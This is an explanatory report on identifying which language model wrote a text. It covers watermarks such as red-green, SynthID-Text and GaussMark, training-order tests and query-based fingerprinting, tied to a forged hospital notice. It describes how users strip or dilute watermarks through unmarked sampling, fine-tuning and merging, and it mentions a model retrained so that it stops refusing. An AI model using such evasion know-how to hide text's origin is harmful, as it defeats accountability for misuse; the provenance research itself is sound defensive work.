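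The correlations were tiny, usually between 0.001 and 0.1, but the evidence accumulates over many examples. The team tested over 40 fine-tunes of Pythia and OLMo, two families of research models with known training orders, and got p-values of about 10⁻⁸ or lower in all but six cases. They used 100,000 tokens of queries for Pythia and 5 million for OLMo. The three weakest results came from small models that fine-tuning had badly damaged. The test also gave strong evidence that the documentation of one Pythia model names the wrong training dataset.

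With only a text to go on, the developer can count how many eight-token sequences the text shares with each batch of training data, then check whether later batches match more often. This takes a lot of text. For one Pythia model, the median p-value was 0.3 with 640,000 tokens and 0.025 with 1.28 million. After the model had trained for 43% longer, the median was still 0.29 with 19.2 million tokens. The method might help estimate how much of a social network's text comes from a model, but a single notice is far too short.

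A second version needs much less text but more computing. The developer repeats the last part of training several times, with the data in a new random order each time, to produce near-copies of the model. If the text is more probable under the original than under the copies, it probably came from the original or a derivative. With very small models trained on children's stories, 320 tokens were enough for a p-value below 0.001. For OLMo 2 7B, 640 tokens gave a median p-value of 0.0014, but the results varied widely because only two near-copies were available.

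The hospital notice is about that long, so this version could in principle work on it. It doesn't need a list of rival models, but a match would point only to the model family, not to one of the four versions, because all derivatives share the base model's training run. Fine-tuning also weakens the signal. In the small models, the test lost power even when fine-tuning used only 1% as many documents as the original training. An outsider would also need the training data and its order, which developers may keep private for copyright or competitive reasons. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that developers could disclose the order of just one part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles.

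## Can a watermark identify a model whose weights are public?

Unlike the signals in the last section, a watermark is one that the developer adds to a model's writing on purpose. An investigator can therefore test a text for one known pattern, often using only a few hundred words, without collecting samples from every candidate model. But users of an open-weight model can turn off most text watermarks, so some researchers have tried to train the watermark into the weights instead.

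### The red-green watermark

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed the red-green scheme on which much of this work builds. To write each token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. The watermarking software changes the logits just before the choice:

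1. It combines a secret key with the preceding token, or several preceding tokens, and uses the result to seed a random number generator.
2. The generator picks a share γ of the vocabulary as the "green" list. The remaining tokens are "red".
3. The software adds a constant δ to the logit of each green token.
4. It recalculates the probabilities and picks a token at random according to them.

The green list changes with the preceding token, so a token may be green in one place and red in another. But the same key and preceding token always give the same list, so anyone with the key can rebuild the lists later.

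Adding δ multiplies a green token's odds against any red token by e^δ, or about 7.4 when δ is 2. If a green and a red token were equally likely, the green token's chance would rise from 50% to 88%. The bias has little effect where only one word fits. A red token with a 99% chance would keep at least a 93% chance, so the model can still write "Obama" after "Barack".

The detector needs the key and the text, but not the model. It rebuilds the green list at each of the text's T tokens and counts the green ones, G. Someone writing without the key should land on a green token with probability γ each time, so the expected count is γT and the variance is Tγ(1 − γ). The test statistic is the distance between the actual and expected counts, measured in standard deviations:

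z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Suppose γ is 0.25 and the detector finds 80 green tokens in a text of 200. The expected count is 0.25 × 200 = 50, and the standard deviation is √(200 × 0.25 × 0.75) = √37.5, or about 6.12. That gives z = 30 / 6.12, or about 4.9. The detector would report a watermark, because z is above the threshold of 4 that Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest. Unmarked text should exceed that threshold about 3 times in 100,000.

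These probabilities are approximate. Under the bell curve that the z-test assumes, a score of 4.9 would occur by chance about once in 2 million texts. If each token independently has a 25% chance of being green, the exact probability of 80 or more green tokens out of 200 is about one in 450,000. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) also reports that the z-score produces more false positives than expected. Repetition can also raise the score. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", writing the name thirty times adds thirty green tokens. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each repeated sequence only once.

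For a given share of green tokens, z grows with the square root of the length. A 50-token text with the same 40% share would score only 2.4, and reaching 4 would take about 134 tokens. The hospital notice is long enough, but its wording also matters. In a test with γ at 0.5 and δ at 2, the detector caught 98.4% of 200-token texts from a small model. Most of the texts it missed were predictable, such as passages the model had memorized. A notice that closely followed a genuine hospital template might be hard to detect for the same reason.

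### SynthID-Text and Claude

The red-green scheme favors some words over others that were just as likely under the model, which can make the writing worse. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind scheme that tries to avoid this by choosing each token through a small tournament. In a three-round version, the software draws eight candidates according to the model's probabilities, with repeats allowed. The key and the last four tokens determine a score of 0 or 1 for every possible token in each round. The software pairs the candidates, advances the one with the higher score in each pair, and settles ties at random. Four candidates remain after the first round, two after the second, and one after the third, which becomes the next token in the text.

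This need not distort the writing. For example, a single round might draw two candidates from two equally likely words, "grey" and "overcast". If "grey" scores 1 and "overcast" scores 0, "grey" wins unless both candidates are "overcast", so its chance rises from 50% to 75%. The scores change with the preceding words, so in other contexts "overcast" has the advantage or the two tie. Averaged over all possible scores, each word still has a 50% chance.

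The detector recalculates the scores for the tokens in the text and averages them over all tokens and rounds. Unmarked text should average about 0.5, and marked text should average higher. As with the red-green scheme, short or predictable texts provide less evidence. Google compared nearly 20 million Gemini replies with and without the watermark and found that the share of thumbs-up ratings differed by 0.01%, which was not statistically significant. It then turned the watermark on for Gemini.

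Claude now also uses a version of SynthID-Text to comply with the EU AI Act, according to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026). By early December, Anthropic listed text watermarks for all 19 Claude models in its support table. Six of the older ones may not mark their text reliably if a customer changes sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how random the word choices are. Anthropic has opened its detector to selected organizations, including regulators, police, journalists and fact-checkers.

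An investigator with access could run the hospital notice through this detector. Like a Content Credential, a positive result would mean only that Claude had probably processed the text, not that it wrote the notice. The watermark contains nothing about the user, the organization or the conversation, so the investigator would still need Anthropic's logs to find the person. A negative result would rule out very little, because a person or another company's AI might have written the notice, or someone might have rewritten Claude's version. If the forger had asked Claude only to correct the grammar, there might also be too few marked words to detect.

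It is less clear whether a positive result could identify a particular Claude model. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, looked for signs of the watermark without the key or the detector. In the basic test, the model finishes sentences that end in certain digits by choosing one of four words, such as the names of fruits. If there is a watermark, those digits should bias the choice in the same way whatever the rest of the sentence is.

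The published version of this test detected no watermark in Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is watermarked. Desyatirikov's experiments on an open model suggest one possible reason. To avoid repeating the same bias, SynthID-Text skips the watermark on a token if the few tokens before it have already appeared in the same sequence. If the software also checks the prompt for repeated sequences, a model that has just copied digits from the prompt will choose the next word without the watermark.

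In a redesigned test, the model had to write out a 40-digit number itself. On Fable, the share of the most common answer varied by 57 percentage points depending on the last digit, compared with 7 and 12 points on two Claude models that were unmarked at the time. Desyatirikov called the result inconclusive because Fable refused 44% of the requests, and did so more often for some digits than for others. An unmarked Qwen model showed a similar variation of 59 points.

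Stronger evidence came in November, after Anthropic had started marking both comparison models. For one of them, Claude Sonnet 5, the shift on identical prompts had grown from 12 to 47 points, and the pattern across digits had a correlation of 0.86 with Fable's. Two newer marked models, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, showed similar patterns, but the other comparison model, Haiku 4.5, still showed little shift. Shared keys would explain the matching patterns, and would mean that a positive result identifies Claude but not the version.

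### Why users can leave it out

Claude's watermark is an inference-time technique, as the AI researcher Raschka notes. It works while the model is running, needs no retraining, and leaves no trace in the weights. Anthropic can apply it to every reply because Claude runs only on servers that Anthropic or its partners control.

The developer of an open model supplies the weights, and the user supplies the computer and the sampling code. The weights produce a list of probabilities for the next token. The developer's recommended code may alter that list to favor green tokens, but the user can sample from the original list instead, as Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*. With γ at 0.25, a 200-token text would then have about 50 green tokens and a z-score near zero, the same as text from a model without a watermark.

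Someone who runs the model in a popular laptop program that lacks the developer's watermarking code will produce unmarked text without knowing it. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that this makes SynthID-Text difficult to enforce on open models. Publishing the watermarking code also means publishing a key, which others could use to mark their own text.

A company that hosts an open model can still watermark the model's replies. If the chatbot company did this with a private key, finding the watermark in the hospital notice would point to the company's service, whichever model it was running. That could be more useful than knowing the model family, but this method needs the company's cooperation and doesn't help with text from someone who runs the same model at home.

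### Training the watermark into the weights

To mark text from copies it doesn't control, a developer has to change the model so that its own probabilities favor the watermark's tokens. The most common approach is watermark distillation, which Gu and colleagues introduced in 2024. The developer trains a student model to imitate a teacher that uses an ordinary sampling watermark. The student, usually a copy of the same model, learns to write marked text without the watermarking code.

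In the simpler variant, the teacher generates many watermarked texts and the developer fine-tunes the student on them. The other variant uses the teacher's full list of probabilities at each step. If *p₀* is the original model's distribution over the next token, *f* is the watermark and *p* is the student's distribution, training minimizes the sum of KL(*f*(*p₀*), *p*) over all the tokens in the training texts. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they match. A perfect student would give every green token its extra probability without any special code. The developer then releases the student's weights, and the detector counts green tokens as before.

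GaussMark changes the weights directly, without training. The developer draws random noise ε from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, adds it to some of the model's weights and keeps a secret copy. In their tests, Gloaguen and colleagues added noise to a single matrix of Llama 2 7B, an older Meta model. To check a text *x*, the detector calculates the gradient *g* of log *p*(*x*) for those weights, which is the direction of change that would most increase the text's probability. If the noisy model wrote the text, this direction should partly line up with the noise. The test statistic is

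Z = (ε · *g*) / (σ‖*g*‖)

For a text unrelated to the noise, Z should have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a high Z is evidence of the watermark. Unlike the red-green detector, this detector has to run the model, so checking many texts takes more compute.

Another method puts the noise in an extra layer at the end of the model. Common open models don't have such a layer, so a user could find it and delete it without damaging the rest of the model.

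### Which changes erase the watermark

People quantize, merge and fine-tune open models for ordinary reasons, and a watermark is of limited use if it disappears when they do. Gloaguen and colleagues call a watermark's ability to survive such changes durability. They watermarked Llama 2 7B in several ways, modified each copy, and had each modified copy continue 100 news texts for 200 tokens each. The table shows the share of continuations that the detector recognized as watermarked at a false positive rate of 5%.

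| Change to the model | Distilled red-green | GaussMark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| Quantization to 8 bits | 99% | 96–99% |
| Quantization to 4 bits | 98–99% | 95–97% |
| Pruning 20% of weights | 99–100% | 98% |
| Pruning 50% of weights | 98–100% | 91–97% |
| Merging with the unmarked original, 30% original | 82% | 82% |
| The same, 50% original | 50% | 68% |
| The same, 70% original | 17% | 33% |
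| Full fine-tuning on web text, 500 steps | 35% | 48% |
| The same, 2,500 steps | 22% | 29% |
| Full fine-tuning on math, 2,500 steps | 55% | 66% |

Quantization and pruning did little damage to the watermark, because both are designed to keep the smaller model's output as close as possible to the original's. Merging the watermarked model with the unmarked original dilutes the changes that carry the watermark. This is a harsher test than most real merges, which would normally combine derivatives of the released, watermarked model.

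Full fine-tuning on general web text also badly weakened the watermark, undoing most of it within 500 steps. The model learned to predict ordinary writing, in which green tokens are no more common than chance. Training an adapter weakened the watermark less. Detection of the distilled watermark fell to 76% after 500 steps on web text and 52% after 2,500, but stayed at 99% after training on math.

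The math results overstate how well the watermark survives fine-tuning, because the test texts were news. Gloaguen and colleagues found that detection dropped much further on math problems, so the watermark fades fastest in the subject that someone fine-tunes for. In the hospital case, if the chatbot company customized its model on medical text, the watermark would be weakest in medical writing such as the notice the investigator is trying to trace.

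Even the good results come from a lenient test, which wrongly flags one unmarked text in 20. With only 100 continuations for each modified model, differences of a few points may be due to chance.

More training can help a watermark survive fine-tuning. Gloaguen and colleagues distilled the red-green watermark into GPT-2, a small early model, using about 9 billion tokens instead of the usual 40 million. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on math, detection at a 1% false positive rate was 81%, against 48% for the usual version. It was 91% for a model that had learned from watermarked probabilities from the start of its training. But after fine-tuning on web text, detection was only 63% for the model distilled on more tokens and 57% for the one watermarked from the start. Repeating the experiment on a large model would also cost far more.

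### Merge-Adversarial Training

Hugging Face hosts over 40,000 merged models, and their makers may have removed watermarks without intending to. Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026), in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, try to prevent this with Merge-Adversarial Training (MAT), which simulates a merge at every step of watermark distillation. The developer starts with a frozen original model, θ₀, and a trainable copy, θ, then repeats these steps:

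1. Take a sample of training text.
2. Calculate the original model's probabilities for each next token and apply the watermark to them. The result is the target. For the red-green watermark, the team changed only the 100 most likely tokens at each position, which helped to preserve quality.
3. Draw a random mixing weight α between 0.1 and 1.
4. Make a temporary merged model with weights αθ + (1 − α)θ₀.
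5. Measure how far the merged model's probabilities are from the target, using the same KL divergence as in ordinary distillation.
6. Adjust θ to reduce that distance, leaving θ₀ unchanged.

After 5,000 repetitions, the developer releases θ and discards the temporary merges. When the mixing weight α is 0.1, the merged model keeps only a tenth of the difference between θ and the original model, so θ has to learn changes that still favor green tokens at that reduced strength. In a smaller test that fixed α at 0.3 instead of choosing it at random, the watermark was less durable at every mixing weight checked, including 0.3, and the writing was worse.

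For their main experiment, Scharff and colleagues added a red-green watermark to Llama 3.1 8B in two ways, plain distillation and MAT. They fine-tuned each version separately on German and on math, then merged each version's two fine-tunes in equal parts. The table shows the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate, with plain distillation first and MAT second.

| Model | English text | German text | Math text |
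|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 98.7% / 98.0% | 98.8% / 99.0% | 95.8% / 96.4% |
| Fine-tuned on German | 35.4% / 33.8% | 14.0% / 17.1% | 25.0% / 28.5% |
| Fine-tuned on math | 34.9% / 36.1% | 41.4% / 39.8% | 21.4% / 24.4% |
| Even merge of the two fine-tunes | 34.8% / 47.0% | 21.6% / 70.4% | 8.3% / 53.0% |

With MAT, the merged model's detection rate on German text was 70.4%, more than three times the rate with plain distillation and well above that of either fine-tuned model that went into the merge. This is probably because merging dilutes the damage from each fine-tune along with everything else, and MAT has prepared the watermark for dilution. For the merging method used here, Scharff and colleagues report an average gain of 25 percentage points and a maximum of 51.

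MAT also works for other watermarks. The team distilled two other sampling schemes into the same Llama model and merged each result evenly with the unmarked original. With plain distillation, detection fell from almost 90% to 7% for one scheme and 2% for the other. With MAT, it stayed at 88% and 87%. The gain was smaller on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, where detection after an even merge was 27% with plain distillation and 45% with MAT. Detection of GaussMark, which the team tested without MAT, fell from 89% to 34%.

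Scharff and colleagues summarize the damage from fine-tuning as a fall from about 98% to 15–25% in the domain of the fine-tuning and 28–40% outside it. Their detailed results show that these ranges describe the MAT version, which scored 17.1% and 24.4% inside the two domains and 28.5% to 39.8% outside them. Plain distillation scored similarly, with 14.0% and 21.4% inside and 25.0% to 41.4% outside. Each figure comes from 500 prompts, so a gap of three points could easily be chance. MAT therefore protects against merging but offers little or no protection against fine-tuning. That isn't surprising, because the simulated merges only move the weights back toward the original model, while fine-tuning can move them in any direction.

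If the chatbot company's medical fine-tuning had a similar effect, the detector would miss about four in five medical texts from the company's model. A positive result would still be useful, because with a detection rate of 20% and a false positive rate of 1%, it is 20 times as likely for a text from that model as for an unmarked one. A negative result is almost as likely for a text from the model (80%) as for an unmarked one (99%).

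MAT needed eight graphics processors for about six hours, compared with four processors for four hours for plain distillation. That is far less computation than training a model takes. Both methods made the text somewhat less natural by the team's measure, and scores on most of the standard benchmarks fell by one to three points. The team did not test the merging methods that randomly discard many of the changes made by fine-tuning.

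### Recording several contributors

A watermark from the original developer does not show who modified the model afterward. Zhang, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *LineageMark*, propose that each contributor in a chain of derivatives use a private key to add a mark before passing the model on. These marks are in the weights, so a checker looks for them in the model's file and not in the text the model generates.

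Each contributor's mark is a string of 32 bits. The contributor's key assigns each bit a group of weights spread across the model and gives every weight in the group a plus or minus sign. To read a bit, the checker applies those signs to the weights in its group and adds them up. A positive total means 1, and a negative total means 0. To write a bit, the contributor nudges the weights until the total is on the correct side of zero by a safety margin.

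For example, take four weights of 0.2, −0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, with the signs plus, minus, minus and plus. Multiplying each weight by its sign and adding the results gives 0.2 + 0.1 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.1. The group already reads as 1, but a small change to the weights could flip it. To reach a margin of 0.5, the contributor moves each weight by 0.1 in the direction of its sign. The weights become 0.3, −0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, which raises the total by 0.4 to 0.5.

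Real groups are much larger, and each bit has copies in several parts of the model. When the copies differ, those with totals further from zero count for more. Another contributor's key gives different groups and signs, so that contributor's nudges should mostly cancel out in the first contributor's totals. The method is also designed to place the nudges in weights that later training and compression are less likely to disturb.

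Zhang and colleagues tested this on three OPT models, an older family from Meta, with 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They added four watermarks to each model one at a time, with full fine-tuning in between, and recovered all four with no bit errors. In a separate test with 12 contributors, they recovered all 12 watermarks. After quantization to 4 bits, more than 90% of the watermark bits were still correct. After fine-tuning at the highest learning rate they tried, far above their normal setting, 78% were correct.

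These results are much better than those for text watermarks, partly because reading millions of weights directly is easier than inferring a bias from a few hundred words. But the method works only if the investigator has the suspect model's weights, and finding a contributor's mark in them would not show that the model wrote the hospital notice. The marks also do not reveal the order in which people worked on the model. Zhang and colleagues did not test merging, and their largest model is small by current standards.

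False matches would become a problem with many contributors. The checker accepts a claim if at least 24 of the 32 bits match, which random bits would do about 0.35% of the time. Zhang and colleagues saw one false acceptance in 200 trials with wrong keys, in line with that figure. A check against 1,000 registered contributors would produce three or four false matches on average. Longer marks should largely solve this, and the team recovered a 512-bit mark without errors. Contributors would have to register their marks in advance, since otherwise anyone could pick a random key, read off the bits it gives, and claim them as their own mark.

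The method also depends on every contributor taking part. The person who retrained the open model in the hospital case so that it would stop refusing requests had little reason to sign the result.

### Why one key identifies only the family

*Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) describes the red-green scheme as "zero-bit" because the detector only determines whether a text is marked. The developer of an open model normally publishes one file, trained with one key, for everyone to download. If the watermark persists in the four versions from the hospital case, all four favor the same green tokens. A z-score of 4.9 on the notice would be strong evidence that a model in that family wrote it, but would not show which one.

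A weak watermark signal is not enough to show that text came from a heavily modified derivative. Fine-tuning lowers the z-score, but so do predictable wording and later editing of the text. The 40% share of green tokens in the earlier example could come from an intact watermark in a formulaic notice or from a damaged one in freer prose.

In principle, a developer could train a separate key into every copy. The developer would have to repeat the distillation for each download and record who received which file, and the record would no longer be reliable once someone shared a copy. The detector would also have to try every key. With 170,000 keys, roughly the number of Qwen derivatives on the Hub, and a threshold of z = 4, an unmarked text would match about five by chance. It would be more practical for the makers of important derivatives to add their own keys. If the chatbot company had done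 this, and its mark was still detectable, the notice might test positive for both the original developer's key and the company's.

A watermark may not reliably identify even the model's family. Watermark distillation works because a model can learn a watermark from marked text, and this could also happen by accident when someone trains a new model on a watermarked model's answers. The new model's text might then test positive even though the model shares none of the original's weights.

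## Can querying a suspect model reveal its origin?

The chatbot company in the hospital case hasn't published its model, but the investigator can query it through the company's website. Asking the model its name is unreliable, so a better test is to send the same prompts to the suspect model and its possible ancestors and measure how similar the replies are.

The investigator also has to compare the suspect with unrelated models, because models trained on much of the same text often agree. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, found that separately trained small models chose the same next token for 33% of prompts on average, and two sizes of GPT-2 for 64%. Agreement on half the prompts could therefore be strong evidence that the chatbot descends from the popular open model, or no evidence at all, depending on how often unrelated models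 of the same kind agree.

### Testing for excess similarity

Nikolić and colleagues turned this comparison into a statistical test:

1. Collect short unfinished sentences, such as "The surgeon prepared the instruments for a delicate". Leave out any that almost every model would finish the same way, such as "To be or not to".
2. Give each sentence to the suspect, the possible parent and several control models. The controls should have similar abilities to the possible parent but no family connection with the suspect.
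3. Record only the first token of each reply. If a service varies its replies at random, repeat the prompt and take the most frequent token.
4. Calculate μ, the share of prompts on which the suspect and the possible parent give the same token. Calculate the same share, μᵢ, for the suspect and each control.
5. Test whether μ is significantly higher than every μᵢ.

The null hypothesis for each control is μ ≤ μᵢ, meaning that the suspect is no more similar to the possible parent than to that control. A standard test for comparing two proportions gives

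z = (μ − μᵢ) / √(2*p*(1 − *p*) / *T*)

where *T* is the number of prompts and *p* is the average of μ and μᵢ. A high z gives a low p-value, which is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if there were no real difference.

Suppose the investigator uses 1,000 prompts and three controls, and the chatbot gives the same token as the popular open model on 520 of them. The results might look like this:

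| Control | Matches with the chatbot | z | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 330 | 8.6 | below 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.0167 |
| B | 410 | 4.9 | 0.0000004 | 0.025 |
| A | 460 | 2.7 | 0.004 | 0.05 |

The limits come from the Holm–Bonferroni method, which corrects for running several tests. Three independent tests, each with a 5% risk of a false positive, would have a 14% risk of producing at least one. The method therefore sorts the p-values from lowest to highest and compares the first with 0.05 divided by the number of tests (here three), the second with 0.05 divided by two, and the third with 0.05. The test identifies the open model as the parent only if all three p-values are within their limits, as they are here. With only 300 prompts and the same percentages, the p-value for control A would be 0.07, too high to identify a parent.

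When there are several possible parents, the test finds the model most similar to the suspect. If that model is a control, the test identifies no parent. If it is a candidate, it must be significantly more similar to the suspect than every other model, including the other candidates. The test can therefore fail to identify a parent when two candidates are nearly identical, such as the "uncensored" version of the open model and its compressed copy.

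### Results on 600 models

Nikolić and colleagues tried the test on more than 600 models from Hugging Face. One benchmark had 100 fine-tuned versions of ten well-known models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, and the other had 383 derivatives of smaller models. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90–95% of the parents the test named were correct (its precision), and its recall, or true positive rate, was 80–90%.

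On the smaller models, increasing the number of prompts from 500 to 2,000 raised recall from 56% to 77% but lowered precision from 95% to 92%. This happened because a larger sample can detect slighter similarities, some of which have nothing to do with descent. The p-value covers the risk that a limited set of prompts has exaggerated the similarity, but not the risk that two models are similar for a reason other than descent, such as training on the same data. Two medical chatbots with no common ancestor might often agree because medical questions have few acceptable answers.

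The result therefore depends heavily on the choice of controls. With only four random controls, precision fell to 55% on the larger models and below 10% on the smaller ones, which included specialized medical and coding models. In the hospital case, the investigator would want other medical models among the controls. But if one of those secretly came from the same open model, it would also agree with the chatbot unusually often, which could hide a real relationship.

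Precision was close to 100% when the experiment tested one named parent at a time. However, the false parents were chosen at random, and a real investigator is more likely to suspect a wrong model that resembles the right one.

The team also cut the number of prompts from 3,000 to 500, with similar accuracy, by drawing 64 candidates for each prompt and keeping the one that best separated the known models. With this method, the usual statistical guarantees no longer strictly apply.

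### Wrong answers, token preferences and random numbers

Comparing next tokens works best when the investigator can send every model plain text to continue. A chat service normally puts the user's message into a template, so the model may respond to an unfinished sentence with a clarifying question instead of continuing it. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) measured the effect using AUC, the probability that a related pair of models scores higher than an unrelated pair. Model Provenance Testing had an AUC of 0.988 when every model received plain text, but only 0.556, barely better than chance, when the chat models received their usual templates.

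Stemma uses multiple-choice questions, so two replies count as the same if they choose the same option, however they are worded. It starts with 3,000 exam-style questions and looks for mistakes peculiar to the source model. It selects questions where the source model keeps choosing the same wrong option when the options are reordered, prefers it by a clear margin, and does not share the mistake with an unrelated model. The 40 best questions become the fingerprint. The suspect model answers each of them with the options in four different orders, and its score is the share of the 160 answers that match the source model's choice.

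In one example, the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B made the same choice as the source model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 39 of the 40 selected questions. Qwen3-1.7B, which Zhang and colleagues treated as unrelated, matched the source on 10, about what random guessing would give. The gap was much smaller on 40 questions picked at random, where the chat version matched the source on 32 and Qwen3-1.7B matched it on 21.

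*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes LLMPrint, which compares a suspect model's preferences between pairs of tokens with those of a base model. For each of about 300 pairs, software searches for a string of tokens to add to the instruction "Randomly output a word from your vocabulary" so that the base model prefers one token of the pair to the other by a small margin, and prefers both to all other tokens. Because the margin is small, an unrelated model may well have the opposite preference. The verifier counts how many preferences the suspect shares with the base model, and accepts a match if the count is well above the average for unrelated models.

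Building the 300 prompts requires the base model's weights, which the investigator has if the base model is open. This took about 60 hours on one graphics processor for an 8-billion-parameter model. If the suspect model's service returns only text, the investigator has to send each prompt about 100 times to see which token is more common, for a total of about 30,000 queries. If the service returns log-probabilities, one query per prompt is enough.

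Simpler prompts can also reveal differences. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) sent ten requests in four languages to 165 models on a commercial service, including requests for a random number, a favorite color and a coin flip. The study usually repeated each request 30 times and cost $34 in total. When asked for a number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times, while Claude Sonnet 5 favored 47 and Llama 3.3 favored 53. A model's fingerprint is how often it gives each answer. The distance between two fingerprints runs from 0 for identical frequencies to 1 for no answers in common.

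The median distance was 0.14 between two halves of one model's answers and 0.46 between different models. At the best balance between the two kinds of error, the test rejected 7.3% of true identity claims and accepted 7.3% of false ones. It was less reliable when the reference answers came from a different host. For 10 of 34 pairs of hosts serving the same model, the distance was larger than between the closest 5% of pairs of different models.

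Tracing a model's ancestry was harder than checking its identity. A model's closest match came from its own family 59.5% of the time, against 18.4% by chance. One model built from DeepSeek V3 was closest to three DeepSeek models, as expected. But NVIDIA's Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B-v1.5, a documented derivative of Llama, was closer to Qwen models than to any Llama model. Bruckner attributes this to heavy further training, which had overwritten the inherited patterns.

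The same study found that Palmyra X5, which the company Writer sells as its own model, was as close to an open Qwen model as two samples from one model normally are to each other. Bruckner reports this as a statistical similarity, not an accusation.

### Changing settings and hidden instructions

The investigator doesn't know the chatbot company's settings, including the temperature. Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *DISTDNA* that lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.8 changed a model's replies slightly more, by their measure, than switching to another model in the same family. A difference between the chatbot's replies and the open model's might therefore be due only to a setting.

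DistDNA deals with this by collecting several replies to each prompt and comparing their distributions. In the simpler version of the method, the software converts the replies with an embedding model, averages the results for each prompt and calculates

*d*² = (1/*t*) Σ ‖*q*ᵢ − *r*ᵢ‖²

where *t* is the number of prompts, *q*ᵢ is the suspect's average for prompt *i*, and *r*ᵢ is the known model's average. Collecting more replies per prompt reduces the random error in these averages. The software also stores eight reference fingerprints for each known model, taken at different settings, and assigns the suspect to the model with the nearest one.

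The main experiment used 20 prompts, four replies to each and 115 known models. Across 36 combinations of settings, the full method identified the exact model 81.3% of the time and the simpler version 80.4%. A trained classifier raised the full method's accuracy to 89.9%. But the correct model was always on the list. An added filter meant to accept 95% of known models also accepted 52% of unknown ones. The chatbot company's customized model would not be on any such list, and Hu and colleagues did not measure how often DistDNA matches a derivative to its parent.

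A service may also give its model a system prompt, a set of hidden instructions that comes before the user's message. These might tell a medical chatbot to keep its answers short and refuse questions about anything else. Li, Zhang and Meng (2026), in *AdaptPrint*, therefore generate questions on the service's own subject. They use the service's answers in three ways:

- They ask each known model the same question and compare the answers.
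- They give each known model the beginning of the service's answer, have it write the rest, and compare this with what the service wrote.
- They put a follow-up question to the service and the known models, with the earlier question and answer as context.

Giving the known models a long piece of the service's own answer should reduce the effect of the hidden instructions, because the models then work from much of the same text as the service. In tests with 12 models under 18 system prompts, AdaptPrint picked the right model from 27 candidates 80.6% of the time with three initial questions and 56% to 66% of the time with one. Li and colleagues tested only two derivatives, both fine-tuned from Llama 3.1 8B, at six settings each. AdaptPrint identified the parent in 8 of those 12 runs.

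### How the methods compare

For methods that can use different levels of access, the table gives the results obtained from text replies alone. "Known model" means the possible parent or a model on the reference list.

| Method | Access needed | Test set | Results on derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Provenance Testing | Text from both models | 483 derivatives, mostly of small models | Found the parent of 80–90%; 5–10% of the parents it named were wrong |
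| LLMPrint | Known model's weights, suspect's text | 463 fine-tuned and 230 quantized models from five base models | Detected 87–96% of fine-tuned and 81–98% of quantized models, depending on the base; at most 1.5% false positives |
| Single-token answers | Text from both models | 165 models on a commercial service | No separate error rate |
| DistDNA | Text from both models | 115 known models | No separate error rate |
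| AdaptPrint | Text from both models | 12 models under 18 system prompts, plus two fine-tuned models | Right in 8 of 12 runs |
| Stemma | Known model's token scores, suspect's text | 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs | Detected 87.8% of related pairs at a 1% false positive rate |

These results don't give a fair ranking, because each team chose its own models and conditions, and the same method can perform very differently in another team's tests. LLMPrint had an AUC of at least 0.94 for every base model in its developers' text-only tests, but 0.516 in the Stemma benchmark. That benchmark mixed plain prompts with chat templates, included several similar Qwen families, and counted merged and distilled models as relatives. LLMPrint's AUC there rose to only 0.615 when the source was a chat model. Stemma was the best of the five methods in the benchmark, but its own developers ran the comparison.

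The survey *SoK: Large Language Model Copyright Auditing via Fingerprinting* (2025) introduced a shared benchmark, LeafBench, with 149 model instances from seven base models and 13 ways of modifying or deploying them. *Reading Between the Lines* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the survey found methods that read the weights directly to be nearly perfect and black-box methods to be less reliable. It attributes the gap partly to random variation in replies and partly to information lost between weights and output. Many steps in a model's calculations can turn different inputs into similar results, so its replies reveal only part of what its weights contain.

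The black-box method ZeroPrint replaces words in a prompt with others of similar meaning and measures how the reply changes. Its developers report that it outperformed earlier black-box methods on LeafBench. On the Stemma benchmark, however, it detected only 19.4% of related model pairs at a 1% false positive rate.

For comparison, *SELF* (2025) describes a method that reads weights. On 65 LeafBench models, it detected 97.9% of related models at the same false positive rate. It and the two other methods tested all missed a merged model that contained only a small share of TinyLlama's weights. Methods that read weights would be a better choice for the three published versions in the hospital case, but not for the chatbot company's private one.

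### Planted fingerprints

To fingerprint a model before release, a developer usually fine-tunes it on a few secret prompts, each paired with a response that other models are unlikely to give. The developer can later send one of these prompts to a suspect model. If the suspect gives the paired response, coincidence is very unlikely, so a single match can be strong evidence of its origin. If it gives a different response, the suspect may be unrelated, or the fingerprint may not have survived.

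Fine-tuning can gradually erase a planted response. A company that trains a model on medical questions is unlikely to include the secret prompt, so its data won't directly teach the model a different answer to it. But the training changes weights that the planted response also depends on, and with enough training the response may disappear.

Merging a fingerprinted model with one that lacks the fingerprint weakens the fingerprint, much as merging weakens a watermark. Long responses are especially fragile because the model has to produce every token correctly. If each token in an eight-token response independently has a 90% chance of surviving the merge, the whole response has a 43% chance. The developer can compensate by planting several short responses and accepting a match even if only some of them survive. Yamabe and colleagues designed MergePrint (2025) to plant fingerprints that resist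 merging.

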